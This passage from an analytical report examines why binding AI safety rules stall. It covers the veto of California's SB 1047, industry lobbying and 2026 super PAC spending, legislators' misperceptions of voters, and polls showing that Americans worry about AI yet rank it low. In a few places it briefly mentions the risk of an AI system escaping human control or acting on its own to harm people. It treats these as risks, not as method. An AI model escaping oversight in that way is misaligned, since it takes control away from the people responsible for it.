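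It is also hard to tell how much anyone spent on this bill. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, its highest for any quarter (Bloomberg Government, *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California*, 2024). But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers. CalMatters (2024) found that Google's filing listed more than 30 bills without a separate amount for each.

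The supporters were fewer, but besides the co-sponsors they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, a large trade union and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

The lobbying may have lost the bill some votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, but nine senators opposed the final version, even though Wiener had made concessions over the summer. Still, most legislators voted for the bill despite the campaign against it, which counts against the claim that politicians in general were the obstacle. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 members of the Assembly. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

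### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He did not say that Californians were indifferent to the risk.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

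Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. The two criticisms are compatible, since a threshold based on size can miss a dangerous small model and also catch a harmless large one. Newsom preferred a test based on where a company uses a system. That test is much more useful for dangers such as unfair loan decisions than for loss of control, since a system could escape before anyone deployed it.

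Newsom's demand for evidence is a version of the argument for waiting, and Narayanan later made a similar criticism of rules that rely on computing power. Politicians rarely list lobbying among their reasons, so its absence from Newsom's veto message doesn't rule it out. Newsom did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor could worry about losing them without being lobbied.

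Newsom's actions over the next year weaken the charge that he simply did what the industry wanted. He appointed a group of experts after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that turned some of the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Campaigners can answer that the veto delayed legislation by a year and that the stronger parts of the original bill were lost.

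### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

After the fight over SB 1047, the industry began to spend on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races. The network wants a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) compares its strategy to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that Republicans thanked for beating Democrats in 2024.

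Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, soon founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its main fund had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Any rules these candidates passed would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors, but Anthropic may expect to comply more easily than they would.

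The table gives the totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the November 2026 elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races not yet called) | 10 of 17 |
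| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly where the result was in doubt. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees, one from the network and one closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost a seat her party had expected to keep. Republicans lost many seats that night for reasons unrelated to AI, so her defeat isn't clear evidence about the network's influence either.

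The June primary in New York's 12th district came closest to a direct contest. Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's law on the safety of frontier models, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, although campaigners often present his defeat as proof of what industry money can do.

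Voters may not have known that these elections had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes advertisements in which the two networks never mentioned AI. One promoted a Utah Republican by quoting Trump's praise of her, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Both networks were paying to influence AI policy, but they evidently thought other issues would win more votes.

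The money could still influence legislators it was never spent against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the Leading the Future network wanted to frighten members of Congress out of working on AI safety. If she is right, its main effect would be to stop bills from being introduced, which election results would not show. But Byron Donalds is a counterexample. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him in the race for governor of Florida, and he then backed the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

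By the autumn the threat had weakened somewhat. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

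The industry spends money on lobbying as well as elections. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. That total includes work for companies that wanted some regulation, such as Anthropic.

Opponents of a federal rule also have an easier task than its supporters. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome delaying tactics, and then avoid a presidential veto. A company opposed to it only has to block it at one of those points. This is the best argument that industry money can delay a popular law, because it holds even if the money persuades few voters and only a minority of politicians.

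### What officials themselves believe

If politicians are the obstacle, one possible reason is that they don't believe AI needs regulating. The best survey evidence comes from US local government. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

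Most of the officials expected AI to do serious damage between 2025 and 2050. Across the two surveys, 83% thought it would increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% expected it to weaken American democracy, but 62% thought it would increase innovation. Hatz and colleagues don't report a question about extinction or loss of control, so these answers don't show whether the officials were worried about long-term AI risk.

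Support for government regulation among the officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while support among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect to be negative over the period up to 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%. Different people answered in each year, but the change is too large to attribute to chance. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though other events may have contributed.

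Officials therefore changed their minds within a year, without a disaster. However, 57% thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and only about three in ten felt well enough informed to make them. They could favour regulation knowing that someone else would have to write it and take the blame. A senator considering an actual bill, under pressure from lobbyists and angry local employers, might answer differently.

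Evidence on national legislators is thinner. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a sizeable group, but we can't infer from their support what the rest of Parliament thinks.

### How politicians judge the future and their voters

Politicians may also put off a rule they believe in because of how they make decisions. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave the same decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians discounted the future differently from citizens, so a government's patience doesn't simply reflect that of its voters. They were also more inclined to stick with a policy when told it was the status quo. In most places, the status quo on long-term AI risk has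 been no binding rule.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American politicians to estimate how many of their constituents supported various policies, then compared the estimates with polling. Across 3,765 responses on nine issues, politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were, and Republicans were furthest off.

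Broockman and Skovron suspect that legislators misjudge opinion in their districts partly because of who contacts them. Republican citizens were especially likely to do so, which meant that the people a politician heard from weren't typical of the district. A form letter against SB 1047 could mislead a legislator in the same way, and so could an organised campaign in its favour. But none of the nine issues in the study was AI. Someone would have to ask legislators to guess their constituents' support for a particular AI rule before concluding that they underestimate it.

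A politician can also know what voters want and still doubt that they will remember it. For *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior* (2024), Jack Lucas and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens. The politicians had a much lower opinion of voters than the citizens did, and tended to see them as short-sighted and little influenced by policy. A politician who believes this has no electoral reason to pass a rule that pays off in ten years, even if voters would reward it. The politicians may be right, since Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness.

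### Support that costs nothing

The polls on SB 1047 asked for opinions that people could offer without giving anything up, so a politician who ignores those opinions may have read voters correctly. AIPI's own July poll gives this argument some support. Asked how they would react if their state representative backed the bill, 47% of respondents said it would make no difference to their vote, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely.

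Taken literally, those answers still favour a legislator who supports the bill. But a loyal Democrat who says she is more likely to vote for a Democratic legislator doesn't add a vote, because she would have voted for him anyway. People are also poor at predicting which issues will matter to them months later, when the campaign is about rents and hospitals.

Opponents with more at stake can outweigh a much larger number of supporters. Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters, of whom 60,000 favour an AI rule and 25,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents would switch their votes over the issue, the legislator gains 600 votes and loses 1,000 by backing the rule. This is true even if the polls are accurate and the legislator understands the voters correctly. A small change would reverse the result, however, since the gains would match the losses if about 1.7% of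 supporters were willing to switch.

Campaigners who blame politicians therefore need voters to care more than they did in 2024, which brings them closer to the view that voters' indifference is the problem. Some think voters have begun to care more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the November 2026 elections that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

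The reply explains why politicians gain little from an early rule, but not why so many of California's legislators voted for one. Some presumably thought it was right, and others may have followed their party or wanted to please its allies. The low electoral reward didn't stop them, though it may have made the bill easier for Newsom to veto. He was in his second and last term as governor, so Californians who wanted the bill could punish him only if he ran for another office.

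## How worried people are and how high they rank AI

In 2024, some American politicians doubted that an AI rule would win them votes. Opinion polls can partly test that guess about the public. By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but they still ranked it well below the economy and healthcare. Few pollsters ask the same people both how worried they are about AI and how they rank it against other issues, so most comparisons of the two combine polls with different samples, dates and wording.

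### Before 2026

In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, AI ranked near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. Each person judged how likely some of the risks were. "Harmful consequences of AI" tied for last place with harm from synthetic biology, at an average likelihood of 45%, while natural disasters came first at 69%. Respondents also expected AI to do less damage than anything else on the list except a failure to address climate change.

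Respondents ranked AI last because they thought the other dangers were even likelier, but their average estimate of 45% suggests they did not dismiss the risk. "Harmful consequences" could mean anything from an unfair hiring program to the end of humanity. When asked about 13 specific problems with AI, respondents rated data privacy the most important and the failure of a critical AI system the least, although the scores were close.

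In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans and estimated that 67% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Only 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to wipe out humanity within fifty years. At least 45% of adults therefore thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass human intelligence, but not to cause extinction within fifty years.

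More Republicans (6%) than Democrats (3%) picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, partly because so many Democrats picked climate change. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of other Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Respondents may have been hiding some of their own worry, or they may have misjudged how worried others were.

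YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. Axios reports that 62% were concerned about AI and 21% excited, and that 86% believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The 86% is compatible with Rethink Priorities' 22%, because a person can agree that AI *could* cause a catastrophe while thinking it very unlikely, and a catastrophe needn't kill everyone. Only the 22% figure indicates how probable people thought extinction was.

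### From April to November 2026

Chapman University questioned 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026 for its annual survey of American fears. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence enters the top 10 fears for the first time"), 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would hurt the economy.

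Those fears ranked third and seventh, but the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, is too wide to separate third place from tenth, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy strach Amerykanów. AI znalazła się tuż obok widma wojny światowej* ("Americans' new fear: AI is right next to the spectre of world war"). Chapman asked about AI specifically for the first time that year, so AI's arrival in the top ten doesn't show that fear had grown. The other AI fears that Marketplace lists from the top 25 concern the environment, jobs and personal relationships, not loss of control.

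The Argument asked the same 3,008 voters whether they thought extinction was likely and which issues they ranked highest. According to Jain, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who didn't rank AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, about 5% ranked AI in their top two (4 of the remaining 73 percentage points).

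Rounding could explain the whole difference between 7% and 5%, so voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were about as likely as anyone else to make AI a top issue. Around two-thirds of those who made it a top issue didn't expect extinction and presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

By September, AI had been in the news for weeks because of incidents at the leading companies and calls from their executives to slow down. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

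In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended two days later, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Associated Press and NORC found a similar balance, with 64% of adults saying AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, the Los Angeles Times reported on 8 October.

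The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September has the highest figure for fear of extinction, with 38% of respondents very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in total. When made to choose between two dangers, more respondents were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The first danger includes some long-term AI risk, since a person could use a very capable system to cause a catastrophe, but many respondents may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance.

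Registered voters rated sixteen issues separately in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and 44% called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh.

Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone from 1 to 19 October. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were their top priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of the voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of healthcare (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). Climate change came last of the eleven issues, at 29%.

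CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, and 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor.

The table sets the main American figures side by side. A dash marks a poll that supplies no figure of that kind.

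| Poll | Dates and sample | Concern or belief | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic survey | published 2019, 2,000 adults | harm from AI 45% likely on average | joint last of 15 risks |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | 22% think extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 4% call AI the likeliest cause of extinction |
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023, 1,001 voters | 86% think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe | – |
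| Chapman University | 7–21 April 2026, 1,221 adults | 51.9% afraid of AI harming politics | third among fears |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 voters | 27% think extinction likely | 6% put AI in their top two issues |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | 73% worry that companies aren't doing enough to prevent serious harm | – |
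| Quinnipiac University Poll | published 30 September 2026, adults | 73% concerned about human survival | – |
| Pew Research Center | published 8 October 2026, registered voters | – | 44% call AI very important, eleventh of 16 |
| AP-NORC | autumn 2026, adults and registered voters | 64% say AI is developing too fast | about 40% of voters want new AI laws as a high priority |
| Exit poll | November 2026, thousands of voters | – | 23% call AI and data centres crucial, 33% a major factor |

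### Whether worry grew

The column for concern is weak evidence that fear of AI rose sharply between 2023 and 2026, because a different choice of polls would show a fall. In 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, according to Rethink Priorities, and in 2026 The Argument's figure was 27%. This 17-point difference probably has more to do with the polls' different samples and questions than with a real drop in belief.

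Polls that repeat the same question are a safer guide, and in 2026 they show little change in opinion. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so chance could explain the rise. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

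Answers to YouGov's question about AI ending humanity have changed more clearly since 2023, but only among liberals. Worry about jobs has risen too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

The September polls therefore show that concern was high, but not that the summer's events caused it. People who were already worried may also have become more certain, which wouldn't change the percentage who say they are worried.

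### How low AI ranks

The sixteen percentages in Pew's survey add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the sixteen issues very important. On average, 51% of voters called an issue very important. AI was seven points below that average, slightly ahead of the size of the federal government (43%) and environment and climate policy (41%).

Among voters who preferred Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. However, Democratic voters were more likely to call issues very important in general, by an average of 13 points per issue, so about two-thirds of the 20-point gap on AI could reflect that general difference. AI was below the average issue in both groups, ranking ninth among Democratic voters and twelfth among Republican voters.

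Nearly every issue gets a much lower figure when the question is open-ended. Gallup's technology category never rose above 1% between October 2025 and July 2026, compared with 73% concern. Figures for other issues drop in a similar way when compared with Gallup's for July (Gallup, 2026), so the gap does not by itself show that people are almost totally indifferent.

| Issue | Very important to their vote (Pew, October) | Most important problem (Gallup, July) |
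|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 4% |
| Education | 62% | 2% |
| Immigration | 59% | 12% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 2% |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| AI | 44% | below 0.5% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

An open question records only what people consider the biggest problem at that moment, and most issues never rank first for more than a few people. The low shares for healthcare and crime in the right-hand column therefore don't mean that Americans are indifferent to them. AI's share was tiny even by that standard, but Gallup measured it before the autumn.

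In a survey of 3,554 adults between 6 and 12 July, Pew asked an open question about what voters most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that 29% named an economic concern and 9% named government ethics, the second-largest category, so at most 9% can have named AI.

Senior congressional staff also expected AI to be a low priority for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

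### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it covers worry or support for rules rather than how people rank AI against other issues. The main exception is Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 survey, in which people in Britain, France, Germany and Poland, like Americans, ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. AI's low priority is therefore not unique to the United States.

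Europeans and Americans gave very similar answers to one early question. The American survey published in 2019 asked whether people agreed that AI and robots need careful management, a statement taken from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Across the EU, 88% agreed, with national figures ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. In Britain, then a member, 91% agreed. In the United States, 82% agreed, but Americans said "don't know" more often. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both the EU and the United States.

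In a KPMG study from early 2023, 71% of people across 17 major countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence that their governments could manage it varied much more by country, from 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore to 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster. But the gap between Singapore and Japan suggests that people who agree on the need for rules can still differ widely in how well they expect their governments to manage them.

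In a November 2026 poll with a blunter question, 59% of Russians considered fears of losing control over AI justified. Neither that poll nor the KPMG study shows where people rank AI among their country's problems, so the gap between how much people worry about AI and how high they rank it remains unmeasured for Russia and Asia.

### Agreement, wording and sponsors

The transatlantic 93% may also be partly due to agreement bias, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them. A pollster can detect this by reading half the sample the opposite statement. For example, if 65% of one half agree that AI will escape human control and 50% of the other half agree that humans will keep control of AI, the two figures add up to 115%. At least 15% of people would then have agreed with whichever statement they heard, so the 65% is partly an effect of the question format.

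In a September CBS News poll, most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet many also wanted development to slow down. A person could consistently hold both views by hoping that China slows down even more. But people can also accept both because each sounds sensible on its own and nobody has asked them which matters more. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

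The answers a poll offers can matter as much as the question. CBS News reports that very few Americans think AI should be stopped completely. In the Quinnipiac poll, published two weeks after CBS News did its interviews, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems and 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac's option was to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and reasonable. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium could therefore each accurately cite one of these polls.

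Two polls from early 2023 disagreed even more. In January, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities noted that Monmouth had interviewed only 805 people and had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, but it wasn't certain what caused the difference. Such a large shift in three months is implausible, so at least one of the figures must depend heavily on how the pollster asked.

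Sponsors can also skew poll results, because they choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and in its 2023 poll 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted faster. Later polls by organisations without that aim also found majorities on the same side, though the Reuters/Ipsos figure was much lower, at 55%.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities tested how framing affects support for a pause on some AI research. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support, and one version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. Opposition rose only slightly, to 25%. Different samples could explain part of the drop, but more neutral wording seems to shrink the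 majority without reversing it.

### The exit poll and data centres

In June, 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues in The Argument's poll, and in the November exit poll 23% called AI and data centres crucial. The two figures can't show how much AI rose, or even that it did, because The Argument made voters choose between issues, while voters in the exit poll could call AI and data centres crucial without demoting anything else. Campaigners could easily misread the exit poll as proof that AI had become an issue that decides votes.

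The exit poll's item was also double-barrelled, meaning that it asked about two things at once. A voter who feared that AI would escape human control and a voter who feared a higher electricity bill would both have said "crucial", and nobody can tell their answers apart.

Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built locally, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In earlier CBS News polling, people opposed data centres because of the effects they expected on the environment and resources. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas then made data centres a central part of their campaigns, so voters had heard a lot about the issue by election day.

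Pew asked about data centres and AI separately. It found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 44% called AI very important to their vote. At least 17% of voters therefore disliked such leaders without considering AI very important to their vote. These voters seem to have seen data centres more as a local nuisance than as a symbol of a dangerous technology.

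The two issues are related, though. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Some voters may therefore oppose data centres because they object to AI itself.

Roughly 8% of voters might have found AI crucial mainly because it could act on its own. This is a third of the 23% who said "crucial", based on the Quinnipiac poll, in which 33% of adults were more concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse. The estimate assumes that the voters who said "crucial" resembled those adults and were all thinking of AI itself rather than electricity bills. The true share could be higher if people who fear autonomous AI feel more strongly about it, and it would be lower if many voters had data centres in mind.

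Voters' own accounts of why they voted are also unreliable. Most Republicans in the exit poll didn't want a new data centre in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so without the issue. To measure how the issue affected votes, a researcher would need to compare similar voters whose candidates took different positions on it.

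### Which kind of apathy the polls support

In 2023 the most common attitude toward the risk of extinction from AI was probably disbelief, mixed with unfamiliarity. About 78% of Americans rated extinction by AI within fifty years as less than moderately likely, and most people rarely worried about AI in daily life. Rethink Priorities suspected that the subject was new to most of its respondents, so some probably had no opinion on it before the survey.

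Disbelief was still the main reason voters ranked AI low in June 2026. Of all voters, 94% left AI out of their top two issues, including 25% who thought extinction likely and 69% who did not say it was. Apathy isn't needed to explain the ranking of the 69%, although a danger can be unlikely and still deserve attention. Low priority or resignation must explain the ranking of the 25%.

By September, lack of awareness had become a poor explanation for public apathy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted development to slow down. The other 31% did not say so, and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, so a sizeable minority may still have known little.

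The autumn figures are stronger evidence than any earlier ones that people give AI low priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, while in Pew's, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. If the two polls had surveyed the same people, at least 29% would have been concerned about survival without calling AI very important. They surveyed different people, so the 29% is only illustrative, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling. Since 44% did call AI very important, "apathy" is the wrong word for much of the public by then. The ranking evidence for Britain, France, Germany and Poland stops in 2025, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 changed priorities there.

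Resignation is the hardest attitude to detect in these polls, because people can support a rule and still expect companies to evade it. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That suggests most people haven't given up, but four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. A pollster would have to ask whether people think a rule would work, as well as whether they want one.

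## Why people set the risk aside, and whether warnings move them

People's own explanations are better evidence than poll rankings of why they give long-term AI risk low priority. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction why they did so. About half said that other problems mattered more or that AI wasn't a threat yet. Fewer than a quarter said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

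### Reasons in people's own words

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* draws on responses from 1,101 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They read the statement and explained why they agreed or disagreed. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could fall under more than one.

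| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Share of all 1,101 |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
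| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column gives minimums, because people who agreed with the statement or had no opinion may share some of these views.

The statement's wording probably inflated the most common reason, that other problems matter more. The statement compares AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and many people objected to the comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Some of them might still support rules on AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Rethink Priorities found that difference while searching the data for patterns, so it needs confirming in a larger sample.

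In about a fifth of the comments, dissenters wrote that the danger is too remote. One person remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation properly. Many seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. That follows only if there will be time to respond later, which few of them discussed. Someone who judged AI by Siri in 2023 might answer differently after using the systems of 2026.

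Most of those who expected humans to stay in control thought a machine can do only what people program it to do. A smaller number expected rules to keep AI safe. One wrote that AI would not become a larger problem "as long as AI is handled correctly from the get-go". People who think this way reject the warning because they assume somebody will act early, so learning that nobody has passed a rule could persuade them to support one.

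The forms of disbelief in the table add up to at most 50%, even if comments about benefits count as disbelief and none of the themes overlap. Among people who reject the statement, low priority and remoteness therefore matter about as much as disbelief. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and they may have reasons they don't give, so answering their stated objection might not change their minds.

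No theme in the table amounts to "nothing can be done". One person wrote, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes," but their comment mainly complained about people ignoring AI's advantages. However, the study would have missed most fatalists, because Rethink Priorities sorted only the comments of people who disagreed that AI risk should be a global priority. Someone who thinks AI is both deadly and unstoppable could easily agree that it should be.

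### Whether AI comes to mind

The Existential Risk Observatory tracks public awareness of AI risk without suggesting AI to respondents. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware of the risk if they mention AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

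Each survey had 300 participants from Prolific. Chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%. The Observatory calls its method rough, because some people contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

Not all of the other 76% are unaware. A person who knows the argument about AI but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are more likely would list those three and count as unaware. The Observatory doubts this happens often because it thinks few people seriously worry about three other extinction risks. Yet Rethink Priorities' dissenters repeatedly mentioned those same three dangers, so the 24% may understate awareness considerably.

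### Resignation in longer conversations

Focus groups bring out resignation better than short written comments do, though they can't show how common it is. In *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults, Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The survey found overwhelming support for more active regulation, so feeling shut out of decisions about AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting rules.

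In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people similarly described technological change as something that happens to them. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. They believed they could improve their own prospects, so they weren't strictly fatalists, but they didn't expect a government to provide the remedy.

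The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore regulations or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men said that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, but most of those men still supported a binding international agreement, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Both groups doubted particular remedies, but neither concluded that every remedy would fail.

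The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants in an exercise on AI risk were more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. They also wanted to avoid relying too much on technology that people don't understand, a worry that connects everyday uses of AI with loss of control.

Other studies focus on AI in everyday life. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* (2025) explored what people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton hoped for from AI and how they experienced existing products and services. It is therefore better evidence of how people view the AI they already use than of how they view extinction risk.

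For campaigners who meet resignation, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends emphasising the people who design and operate AI, so that the public can see how to influence it, and moving away from stories of inevitable harm. This is consistent with the extended parallel process model, in which a warning works best when people believe in the remedy. However, the institute focuses mainly on bias and social justice, and it is easier to show people that they can influence a hiring program than a race between two superpowers.

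### The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

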